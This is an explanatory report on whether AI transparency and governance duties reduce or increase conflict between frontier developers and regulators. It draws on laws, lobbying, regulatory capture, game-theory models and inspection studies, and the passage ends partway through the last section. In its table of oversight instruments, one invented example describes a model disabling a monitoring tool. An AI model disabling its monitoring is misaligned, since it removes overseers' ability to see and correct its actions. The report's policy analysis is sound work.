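# Do transparency and governance requirements reduce or increase conflict between AI developers and regulators?

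## Transparency duties, oversight arrangements and how conflict is measured

AI transparency and governance requirements are binding or voluntary rules under which companies that train AI models give outsiders information about those models and let them check it. A company may have to publish its plan for managing severe risks, tell a government office when a model has caused harm, give outside testers access, or show a model to officials before releasing it to customers. The duties fall mostly on frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act impose such duties, and the US federal government has its own arrangement for seeing models before release.

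In this report, a transparency obligation is a legal duty to give the public or a government body information about a model, its risks or its incidents. A governance arrangement is the broader system of oversight, which includes audits, access for evaluators, codes of practice and approval before release. People disagree about whether either one improves or worsens relations between developers and regulators. Those relations are adversarial when the two sides withhold information, sue, threaten or punish instead of sharing information and correcting problems.

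### The case that disclosure calms things down, and the case that it does not

The main argument that transparency reduces conflict is that disclosure gives regulators better options. A regulator that cannot see inside a company can either do nothing or write a rule crude enough to cover everything it fears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which developers describe their practices and someone independent checks the description. Officials can then see whether they need further rules and can assign scarce enforcement staff to the companies that warrant it. Developers also benefit, because a verified record of good practice reduces their exposure to lawsuits and disclosure makes it visible when a rival cuts corners.

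In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic made the related argument that disclosure is an interim step for the months or years that agreed safety standards will take to develop. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quoted the company's reason for not writing fixed standards sooner, which is that evaluation methods go out of date within months. On this view, disclosure spares developers and regulators a fight over a bad rule. It might also build public trust. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, found that most people agree that the industry needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

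Tobacco is the historical example used to argue that transparency reduces conflict. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Lawsuits eventually forced the documents out, and the 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawsuits are predictable when a new technology injures people and its makers have been opaque. That seems right, but the tobacco cases are limited evidence about conflict with regulators, because the companies' opponents were injured smokers and state attorneys general, not a regulator in regular contact with them. A cigarette maker that had published its findings in the 1950s might also only have been sued sooner. Bommasani and colleagues expect companies with suspect safety practices to be the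 most exposed, so the more careful claim is that disclosure lowers conflict for developers with a good record.

The pessimistic claim rests on the fact that anything a company discloses can be used against it, while staying silent has almost no downside. In *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended a greater flow of information about AI systems partly because it would help build records for law enforcement. NTIA meant this as a benefit, but a company's lawyer would read it as a warning. Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules. As Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson point out in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), the more regulators learn about what a firm can do, the better they can design and justify such rules. Economists call the resulting incentive to hide information the ratchet effect.

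Two jury verdicts against social media companies have heightened the worry. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, the plaintiffs relied heavily on evidence of the companies' internal conduct to win. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* argues that legal risk may likewise push AI companies to limit what they study, write down or share. If this became widespread, a disclosure duty could leave regulators knowing less than before, because companies would have fewer records to disclose.

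The second complaint concerns trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. One person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that their most closely guarded information can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If so, careful drafting cannot completely separate the two, and some disputes over redactions are unavoidable.

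The third complaint is delay. When a report or test must be finished before release, the developer's schedule depends on another party's timetable. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, led an industry coalition against SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers to make a positive safety determination before they began training certain models. The coalition also objected that the bill's requirements were vague and carried harsh, potentially criminal, penalties. The governor vetoed the bill.

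These two positions have more in common than their advocates tend to admit. Both describe information passing from a party that might prefer to withhold it to one that can act on it. They disagree about what the second party does next, which depends heavily on the policy instrument.

### Who receives the information, when, and with what power

In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst read 129 enacted and proposed AI rules from Europe, the United States and Canada, nine-tenths of them American. They found six recurring kinds of transparency measure: human involvement in decisions, assessments, audits, disclosures, inventories and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). These categories describe what the company must do. For studying conflict, it is more useful to classify measures by who receives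 the information, when they receive it, and what they may do in response. The examples below are invented.

| Instrument | Recipient | Timing | What the recipient may do | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Public | Before release | Criticise; in some laws a regulator may fine a developer that breaks its own framework | A developer posts the test score at which it would hold back a model that can help make pathogens |
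| Model report | Public | At release | Nothing beyond criticism, unless the report is false | A developer publishes a summary showing that its new model failed three of forty security tests |
| Incident report | Regulator | After an incident | Ask questions; fine a late report | A model disables a monitoring tool, and the developer notifies a state office the following week |
| Information request | Regulator | Usually after release | Ask; fine a false or missing answer | An agency wants the test logs behind one sentence in a model report |
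| Outside evaluation or audit | Evaluator, sometimes then the public | Before or after release | Publish, within the terms of access | Testers spend a month inside a company and publish a review with two paragraphs blacked out |
| Code of practice | Regulator | From signature onwards | Check conduct against the code; look harder at companies outside it | A developer signs, and officials accept the code's procedures as evidence that it meets the law |
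| Government access before release | Government testers | Before release | Ask for changes, with no formal power to stop the launch | Officials test a model for three weeks and request a stronger safeguard |
| Approval before release | Regulator | Before release | Block | An agency withholds a licence until the developer repairs a fault |

Real laws combine several rows of the table, and the combination can change how a company behaves under each. For example, under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a guide by the research organisation METR. That risk gives a prudent lawyer reason to want the framework's promises to be shorter, vaguer and less ambitious than they would be if the law required publication but set no penalty.

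For outside evaluation, the entry in the fourth column often comes from a contract rather than a statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information, combined with continuing evaluation against relevant standards. Current practice falls short of this definition, as developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

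Developers do not always want the weakest instrument. Anthropic had proposed disclosure as an interim step, but in its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* it called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". It asked for public risk reports, a published review by an independent evaluator, security details for a government agency on request, and legal authority for government to block or deter dangerous deployments. These measures cover most rows of the table, including the last.

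### Observing conflict and delay

Lawsuits are the easiest sign of conflict to count. From the 1980s, American agencies tried drafting some rules in formal negotiation with the affected parties, partly in the hope of fewer court challenges. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that 6 of the 12 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had negotiated were challenged in court. Government Executive's *Study* (1998), drawing on the same research, put the rate for all EPA rules at about a quarter. With only 12 rules, there would be six or more challenges about one time in eighteen even if each rule independently had the ordinary one-in-four chance of being challenged. The finding is therefore decent evidence that negotiation did not reduce litigation, but weaker evidence that it increased litigation.

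A lawsuit also does not necessarily mean a broken relationship. Coglianese (1996), in *Litigating Within Relationships*, found that the outside groups with the most sustained ties to the EPA were the most likely to sue it. These groups kept working with the agency even as they took it to court. Litigation also depends on national habits. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, the political scientist Robert Kagan describes "adversarial legalism", a style of making and applying policy through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers. Kagan attributes its strength in the United States to greater distrust of government bureaucracy than in most parliamentary democracies. Ten lawsuits in California and none in Brussels would therefore be weak evidence of which law had caused more ill feeling.

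A regulator that issues a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, has stopped expecting a voluntary answer. The process is slow, and Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson note that a firm determined to resist can usually go through several stages of administrative and judicial review. They also describe a less open form of conflict, in which the firm answers exactly what the regulator asked and volunteers nothing else. Such answers are of little use to an agency that does not yet know what to ask for. Agencies can learn even less by gathering the information themselves. When the US Food and Drug Administration tried to establish in its own laboratories that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, staff repeated tests hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. More valuable information came from inside the industry. Late and evasive disclosure probably matters more than litigation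 for AI oversight, but it is much harder to count because an outsider would have to know what the company left out.

Refusals to sign a code of practice are useful evidence of conflict because they are public and dated, though a company that refuses may still comply with the underlying law in another way. Lobbying also leaves records. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. The count includes both people fighting a rule and people helping to write it, so the text of the objections is often more informative, since it at least shows which requirements a company would resist and why. For example, the BSA, a software trade association, objected to "vague and unworkable" incident reporting duties and premature reliance on third-party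 audits in one of California's AI bills.

The three usual measures of delay are all imperfect. The first is the number of days between a model being ready and customers getting it, but only the developer knows when the model was ready. The second is the list of markets where a developer launches late or not at all. Anyone can observe this, but copyright or privacy law might explain the gap just as well as a safety rule. The third is compliance cost, which includes staff time, evaluators' fees and lawyers. Companies supply most of these figures themselves, and regulated firms have an incentive to overstate them. Some delay is also intended, and release dates alone don't show whether a developer spent two weeks repairing a safeguard or waiting for an official to reply.

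### Quiet relations and regulatory capture

All these measures could be zero, with no lawsuits, refusals to sign or delayed releases, either because the regime is well designed or because the regulator has stopped regulating.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Influence alone does not qualify, since officials need the industry's expertise. Capture also does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. Officials who depend on companies for facts may come to interpret those facts as the companies do. Frontier AI has all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make a sector prone to capture: rapid innovation,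 a wide information gap and concentrated resources.

Whether capture has already happened depends heavily on how it is defined and measured. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though most worried that industry would bring about rules that were too weak, or none. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles published around four policy events and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Under the stricter two-part definition, making that argument is influence, and it becomes capture only if it succeeds and leaves the public worse off. The 249 cases are evidence of a lot of industry pressure, but they don't show how often it worked.

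Regulators can also come under political or professional pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had begun reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A regulator swayed by professions that AI threatens could be hostile to developers without overseeing them any better.

Court records support the same conclusion. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air emissions and found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them, despite evidence that many had problems from the public's point of view. Judged by lawsuits, those rules would have looked successful.

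Awkwardly, good oversight may need some of the same closeness. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argue that a regulator learns most from a cooperative source inside the industry who answers follow-up questions and explains the background, and that such exchanges need some privacy. They even say that selective capture by individual firms can serve the public if the firms give up information in return. Productive and corrupted private conversations both produce little visible conflict, so telling them apart requires checking whether the regulator learned something new and whether the developer then changed anything.

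### Trouble often comes before the law

Even perfect measures of conflict would not settle whether transparency rules cause it, because lawmakers often impose rules in response to events that also cause conflict. Kagan expects accidents, environmental disasters and corruption scandals to keep recurring, and new regulations to follow them. For example, after a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, US road safety regulators opened a rulemaking and eventually issued new standards. A comparison of the tyre industry with one that had fewer accidents would show more regulation and more conflict, but the blowouts would explain much of both.

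A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten of twenty industries suffer a scandal. Eight of those ten get a disclosure law, as do two of the other ten. The laws have no effect on litigation, but 80% of the scandal-hit industries end up in court, compared with 10% of the others. About 66% of the industries with a disclosure law will then be in litigation, compared with 24% of those without one, and a careless reader would conclude that disclosure nearly triples conflict.

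The bias can also run the other way, because any study of enacted laws leaves out bills like SB 1047, which drew fierce opposition and never took effect. The laws that remain will tend to be ones that companies could accept. Companies also fight hardest while a bill can still be changed, so a before-and-after comparison that starts during that fight will make the law appear to reduce conflict that would have fallen anyway once the lobbying ended.

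Researchers can work around this by randomising which firms an inspector visits, comparing places that adopted the same rule at different times, or comparing firms just above and just below a legal threshold. These methods need many cases. An environmental agency oversees thousands of plants, but the thresholds in frontier AI laws cover only a handful of companies, most of them large enough to provoke a dispute for reasons unrelated to the rules.

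## Game models of developers and regulators

There are only a handful of frontier developers to compare, so much of the reasoning about how they and their regulators will treat each other relies on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game model needs no record of past disputes, because the modeller assumes what each side wants and works out when two self-interested parties would cooperate. Such a model cannot establish whether a particular law will cause conflict, but it helps identify the point on which optimists and pessimists about transparency disagree.

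### Why a single encounter ends badly

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled enforcement as a repeated game and illustrated it with two air pollution cases in California. In one, a firm changed its production process with the local agency's tacit consent. The change cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years, delaying its own modernisation, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. Scholz roughly estimated that cooperation cut pollution by 100 tons a year and cost the firm $2 million, while the legal fight cut it by 75 tons at best and probably cost the firm more than $3 million.

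Both sides did worse by fighting, but each had good reason to distrust the other. A flexible agency relies on the firm's estimates, which the firm may inflate. A firm that pays for a new process can't be sure the agency won't later demand the scrubber as well. Even in the cooperative case, the firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

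The table below reduces the problem to points. The firm's payoff comes first and the regulator's second. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An AI developer might comply by telling officials about a weakness in a safeguard and repairing it, or evade by answering only the exact question asked. A flexible regulator accepts a sensible repair, while a strict one enforces every rule exactly as written.

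The firm gains a point by evading, whether the regulator is flexible (4 instead of 3) or strict (2 instead of 1). The regulator also gains a point by being strict, whatever the firm does. In a single encounter, the firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, so each gets 2, although each would get 3 if the firm complied and the regulator was flexible. In this prisoner's dilemma, the two sides become adversaries even though neither bears the other ill will.

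### How repetition and detection change the result

Firms and regulators usually meet more than once, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time. In Scholz's model, the regulator plays tit for tat. It is flexible with every firm that complied in the last round and strict with every firm that evaded. Using the dollar figures from the pollution example, a firm does better by complying if it values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today. A corporation with a 20% cost of capital values that dollar at about 80 cents, so all but the most hard-pressed firms should comply.

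That calculation assumes that the regulator knows by the end of each round what the firm did. Regulators often don't know this, which is largely why transparency obligations exist. Imperfect detection is easiest to model with a harsher regulator than Scholz's, one that stays flexible until it detects evasion and is then strict for good. Let q be the probability that the regulator detects an evasion in the round it happens, and let d be the discount factor, the value today of one point in the next round. The firm gets T (4 points) for evading a flexible regulator, R (3 points) for mutual cooperation, and P (2 points) once the regulator has turned strict.

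A firm that evades once gains T − R immediately. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later round. In today's terms, that stream of losses is worth (R − P)(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Complying pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

(T − R)(1 − d) ≤ d · q · (R − P)

Since T − R and R − P are both 1 here, the condition reduces to d ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the regulator catches one evasion in four, only firms with a discount factor of at least 0.80 will comply. If it catches three in four, the threshold falls to 0.57. A firm that values a point next year at 0.7 points today would evade the poorly informed regulator and comply with the well-informed one. This formalizes the optimists' argument, since incident reports, information requests and outside evaluations are all ways of raising q.

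Besides interest rates, Scholz's discount factor includes the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be another round, so a company near bankruptcy has little reason to protect its reputation. The same might be true of a developer that expects the next model or two to decide who wins the market. Slow discovery also lowers the discount factor. If the regulator takes two years instead of one to learn what a firm did, a factor of 0.8 per round becomes 0.64. A duty to report quickly could therefore help even if it revealed only what the regulator would eventually have found anyway.

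The regulator is also tempted, because being strict with a firm that has complied earns it 4 points instead of 3. Firms notice strictness at once, so q is effectively 1 for the regulator, and it should resist if its own discount factor is at least 0.5. But officials leave and governments change. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recount in *Responsive Regulation* that the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of their 1977 peak, and that a public backlash then pushed them to 30% above the 1977 level by 1984. A firm that expects swings like these has less reason to invest in a good record. Scholz adds that an agency under pressure after a well-publicised catastrophe is likely to crack down on every firm, including those that had cooperated.

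### The ratchet effect

So far disclosure has changed only the chance of catching an evader. Now suppose the regulator also uses what compliant firms disclose to set stricter standards, so that R falls from 3 to 2.5. The gain from evading rises to 1.5 and the loss from detection falls to 0.5. With q at 0.75, the threshold returns to 0.80, its level when the regulator caught only one evasion in four, so the ratchet effect cancels the whole benefit of better detection.

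| Detection probability (q) | Reward for cooperating (R) | Lowest discount factor at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.57 |

The effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen, and other numbers would produce a net gain or a net loss. The fourth row, which may be the most worrying, describes a disclosure duty that candid firms answer fully and evasive firms answer with vague paragraphs. The regulator gets no better at detecting evaders, candid firms face stricter standards, and fewer firms find it worthwhile to comply than before the law. Scholz reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. In that example, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.92 when an agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but not evasive ones, because freedom from close supervision was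 one of the rewards for cooperating.

An agency can gradually make enforcement stricter without writing new rules. Scholz imagines an agency that regulates 100 firms and has $100 to spend on enforcing the law against each. As firms begin to cooperate, they need less monitoring, and the agency spends the savings on closer scrutiny of all of them. If this continues, the agency eventually treats fully cooperative firms as strictly as it once treated evaders. Each firm still complies, because a lone evader would attract nearly twice the original scrutiny. The firms' only defence is to resist together, which Scholz thought difficult because any one firm does better by complying while the others resist. A handful of frontier developers would probably find it easier to resist together than 100 firms would.

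Raising R is a possible remedy, as the last row of the table shows. An increase from 3 to 3.5, with detection still at one in four, lowers the threshold by exactly as much as tripling detection did. In Scholz's own example, letting cooperative firms meet a rule's purpose by methods that cost 10% less lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.23. A safe harbour, which protects a firm from penalties if it follows a stated procedure, should also lower the threshold. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the choice of policy tools in the AI supply chain and finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety but cut the profits from adopting AI. Subsidies raise both, at the public's expense.

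A competitor can also use a disclosure against the company that made it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and may warn the people who could defend against it. The warning also gives rivals some indication of how far the laboratory's research has progressed, and a rival may respond by making its next investment sooner. The most advanced laboratories lose the most when rivals speed up, so they withhold more warnings than others do. In one of the model's equilibria, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to prompt the rival to invest sooner. Adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce that response. The warnings in Ding's model are voluntary, so reports that the law required from every laboratory, with the same contents and on the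 same schedule, might reveal less about who is ahead. The result still supports sending some kinds of information to a government office instead of publishing them.

### False alarms and forgiveness

A policy of never forgiving violations can work only if the regulator makes no mistakes, and AI regulators will make some. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that an evaluator without direct access to a model has to infer compliance from the model's behaviour on a finite set of test questions, so a model that fails on one set may pass on another.

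Suppose the regulator wrongly flags a compliant firm in 5% of rounds. The threshold for compliance becomes 1/(1 + q − 2f), where f is the false alarm rate. With q at 0.75, it rises only from 0.57 to 0.61, but a false alarm rate of 25% would undo the entire incentive gained by tripling detection. The larger harm accumulates over time because blacklisting is permanent. After 20 rounds the regulator will have blacklisted about 64% of the firms that have done nothing wrong, and eventually it will blacklist all of them. Blacklisted firms will then start evading, because under a strict regulator evasion earns 2 points and compliance earns 1.

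If the regulator is instead strict for only two rounds and then gives the firm a fresh start, a compliant firm with the same 5% risk spends about one round in eleven in conflict. But this weakens deterrence, since the threshold rises to about 0.84 and some impatient firms will decide that the gain is worth two bad rounds. How long the penalty should last therefore depends on how often the regulator is wrong. Scholz also objected that permanent blacklists give firms already on the list no reason to reform.

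Existing regulators seem to have reached this conclusion without a formal model. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed official guidance need only prevent the failure from recurring. Regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since even a good governance system only reduces risk. So although the law formally requires the firm to achieve an outcome, regulators apply a standard closer to due diligence.

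Knowing each firm better would help more than making the penalty gentler, but it requires staff. Scholz cites figures showing that the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites while California's Milk and Dairy Division had one for every 63, and says the dairy inspectors had a more cooperative reputation. An AI regulator has very few firms to watch, which should favour cooperation if it can hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

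### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite adapted tit for tat into a strategy for public agencies and called it responsive regulation. The agency begins with persuasion, escalates to penalties when a firm fails to cooperate, and eases the penalties when the firm improves. They describe the strategy as "provokable but forgiving".

Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's available responses as a pyramid, with the mildest at the wide base, because the agency uses them most, and the harshest at the narrow top. For a hypothetical AI developer that had filed a misleading model report, the levels might be a phone call, a formal question, a public warning, a fine, and finally an order to withdraw the model. They propose a second pyramid for styles of regulating a whole industry, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed government commands higher up. Between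 these is "enforced self-regulation", under which each firm writes its own rules and the government ratifies them, then enforces them if the firm does not. A law that fines a developer for breaking its own published safety framework comes close to this. But if officials do not have to approve the framework first, they have no chance to reject a vague one.

A more surprising claim is that an agency with harsher penalties will use them less. In the game, if the firm's payoff under a strict regulator falls from 2 points to 1, the threshold at a detection rate of one in four drops from 0.80 to 0.67, so more firms comply and there are fewer to punish. This works only if firms believe the threat. A developer may doubt that any official would order the shutdown of a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day, and an agency whose only milder option is a phone call might struggle to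 deter ordinary evasion.

Penalties for the worst firms also affect how other firms behave. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that about 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will never obey, and the other 75% will probably obey if they see a convincing threat against the 5%. This is a rule of thumb from one man's experience, but it explains why an agency that is lenient with everybody may lose the cooperation of firms that were willing to cooperate.

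Critics doubt that agencies can tell which firms deserve leniency. Many US workplace safety inspectors recalled at least one firm that had cooperated until inspections became relaxed and then quietly cheated. Rechtschaffen (2000) favoured keeping deterrence-based environmental enforcement and supplementing it with more compliance help, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) recommends five regulatory tasks for AI, drawn from work by Black and Baldwin, later theorists of responsive regulation. The first is detecting noncompliance, without which an agency does not know when to escalate enforcement.

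The other danger is regulatory capture, because the repeated, friendly dealings that sustain cooperation also give a firm time to win officials over. This may not take much. In Scholz's pollution example, if an agency values the political support it earns by being flexible more than avoiding 25 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm will then evade in every round.

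Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is "tripartism", which gives public-interest groups real power as a third party in the relationship. An outside group that can see what the agency and the firm have agreed can object if the agency has been too generous. Ayres and Braithwaite do not want to eliminate every form of capture, because they think some forms leave the public better off. Scholz had already warned that groups that benefit from regulation can use bad publicity, lawsuits and accusations of favouritism to make an agency strict with everyone, which also destroys cooperation. A third party therefore helps if it punishes the agency only for being lenient with evaders.

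### Models of AI users, developers, regulators and media

In recent models of AI regulation, journalists and other commentators do the monitoring. The models use evolutionary game theory, in which each player belongs to a population and occasionally compares its payoff with another member's. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate the best strategy, so behaviour with higher payoffs spreads.

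*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with four populations. Users either follow commentators' recommendations about whether to adopt an AI product or never adopt it. Developers make safe or unsafe products, regulators enforce the rules or don't, and commentators investigate or guess. In the main runs, a developer earns 4 points when a user adopts its product, but loses 0.5 for making the product safe, or 1.5 if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. A regulator also earns 4 points from adoption, as if taxes on AI sales funded it, but loses points for enforcing the rules effectively. Commentators gain or lose reputation depending on whether they are right.

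The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, unsafe products find no users and developers build safe ones. Regulators then stop enforcing, since they would be paying to look for offenders who are not there. If commentators report on regulators instead, users adopt AI only where regulators do their job, and a regulator that neglects enforcement loses the income that adoption brings. In that version, full cooperation by all four groups is stable when three conditions hold:

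- Enforcing the rules costs a regulator less than it earns from adoption.
- Making a product safe costs a developer less than the penalty for an unsafe one.
- Investigating costs a commentator less than p × (b + c), where p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reputation earned by being right and c is the reputation lost by being wrong.

When the reputational stakes are too low to justify investigating, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads. Suppose that a guess is right half the time and a wrong report loses 1 point of reputation. If an investigation takes resources worth 0.5 points, any reward for accuracy makes it worthwhile. If it takes resources worth 5 points, the reward must exceed 9 points.

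Balabanova and colleagues conclude that transparency must extend beyond AI systems to the institutions around them, including regulators. The same group had found earlier that effective regulation required users to base their trust on how well regulators were performing. If users in the model adopt AI regardless of what regulators do, a regulator earns the same income whether or not it enforces the rules, so it avoids the cost of enforcing them. Most disclosure proposals concentrate on what developers should reveal, and this is a good argument for requiring regulators to publish their inspections, findings and penalties too.

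The model is weaker evidence about conflict. Transparency enters the game only as a lower cost of investigation, so the model excludes by assumption the ratchet effect, in which what a developer reveals leads to a stricter standard. It also counts unsafe products and idle regulators, not disputes. When commentators watch developers well, regulators stop working, which is why their relations with developers are peaceful.

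Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, removed regulators and let users choose between a free media outlet that guesses and a careful one that charges. Safe development can spread in this model, but it fails if the careful outlet is wrong too often or if either reporting or safety costs too much. If every user follows the careful outlet, a developer whose safety costs equal a tenth of its revenue from adoption will build safely only if the reports are right more than 55% of the time. The threshold rises to 75% if safety costs equal half of that revenue. Once nearly all products are safe, users do better by cancelling their subscriptions and adopting everything, and developers can then build unsafely without being noticed.

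### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a game between a user, a developer and a regulator. Either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three parts. The players received the payoffs in a prompt and chose without communicating. In some games users trusted AI without knowing how the regulator behaved, and in others they could base their trust on the regulator's public reputation. The results of single-round games differed considerably from the theory.

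| Can users see the regulator's reputation? | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Users usually trust; developers and regulators defect | Users mostly refuse; developers are mixed; regulators enforce more often as rewards rise | Close to GPT-4o when enforcement is cheap; all three cooperate when it is expensive |
| Yes, and enforcement is cheap | All three cooperate | All three tend to cooperate | Users refuse; developers and regulators defect |
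| Yes, and enforcement is expensive | Users refuse; developers and regulators defect | More cooperation than predicted | Users refuse; developers and regulators defect |

Making the regulator's reputation public therefore improved relations among GPT-4o players and badly damaged them among Mistral players. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators began by cooperating but did so less and less, although Scholz's argument implies that cooperation should increase when the same parties keep meeting. Cooperation among Mistral players fell and then recovered. If the players knew that the game would stop after ten rounds, the theory predicts some decline, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in a round they believe to be the last.

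Balabanova and colleagues ran their four-player game with the same two language models. When commentators investigated developers, the simulated regulators did not enforce, as the theory predicted. This is weak evidence for the theory, because one of the sample prompts gave the regulator −1 point for enforcing and 4 for not enforcing when everyone else behaved well. When commentators investigated regulators, the simulated regulators still mostly failed to enforce, contrary to the theory's prediction. The case for transparent regulators therefore depends on the equations, with little support from the simulations.

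Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the players' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes absorbed from training text, including public distrust of institutions. They warn that the results depend heavily on which language model is used. The direction of the bias also varies. In two standard economic games, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models cooperated more than theory predicted when prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which both sides could gain. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also several generations old. These experiments help show how such models might behave if a company or agency delegated decisions to them, but they are poor evidence of how a company with lawyers, shareholders and a release schedule will respond to a regulator.

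### What the models cannot show

The algebra reduces the dispute over transparency to two quantities: how much a disclosure duty raises the chance of catching evasion, and how much it lowers the reward for candour. Neither can be derived from a model, even one with computer-checked proofs. Field experiments with inspection and publicity in other industries offer some guidance on detection, but how much a frontier developer loses by being candid depends on what regulators, courts and rivals do with the information. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI audits and adoption, includes proofs checked in the verification language Lean, but some of its results still depend on explicit assumptions. The proofs guarantee that the conclusions follow from those assumptions, which may or may not describe a real company.

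Evolutionary models are also an awkward fit for frontier AI. Balabanova and colleagues simulated 100 developers and 100 regulators, each copying more successful members of its own group. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and each jurisdiction has one or two regulators with no nearby peers to copy. With so few actors, one stubborn chief executive or a change of government could affect the outcome more than the group's average behavior does.

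The newer models have not filled the gap. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies repeated dealings between users and developers but does not treat regulators as players who adapt. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation and suggests a transparency mandate as a possible extension, but does not study one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

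Scholz's game begins after the law is in place and treats lobbying and rulemaking as background. It therefore leaves out conflict over a bill and any changes companies make before enforcement begins. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, found that the prospect of regulation alone often leads companies to formalise their practices. A model that starts on the day a law takes effect would include that improvement in its baseline.

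Finally, a firm in these games can only comply or evade, and a regulator can only be flexible or strict. The games therefore cannot represent a company that sues its regulator while continuing to work with it, as the groups Coglianese studied did.

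## Randomised trials of inspection, auditing and publicity

The best evidence on how oversight changes real firms' behaviour comes from studies in which firms were selected for closer scrutiny at random, or nearly so. The selected firms should have been similar to the others beforehand, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the scrutiny. These studies cover workplace safety and industrial pollution, not AI.

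### Inspections, injuries and jobs

California's safety inspectors used to choose some firms in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, according to a US Department of Labor review with the same title. Sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings and survival did not detectably change, although a study of this size could miss a small effect on any of them.

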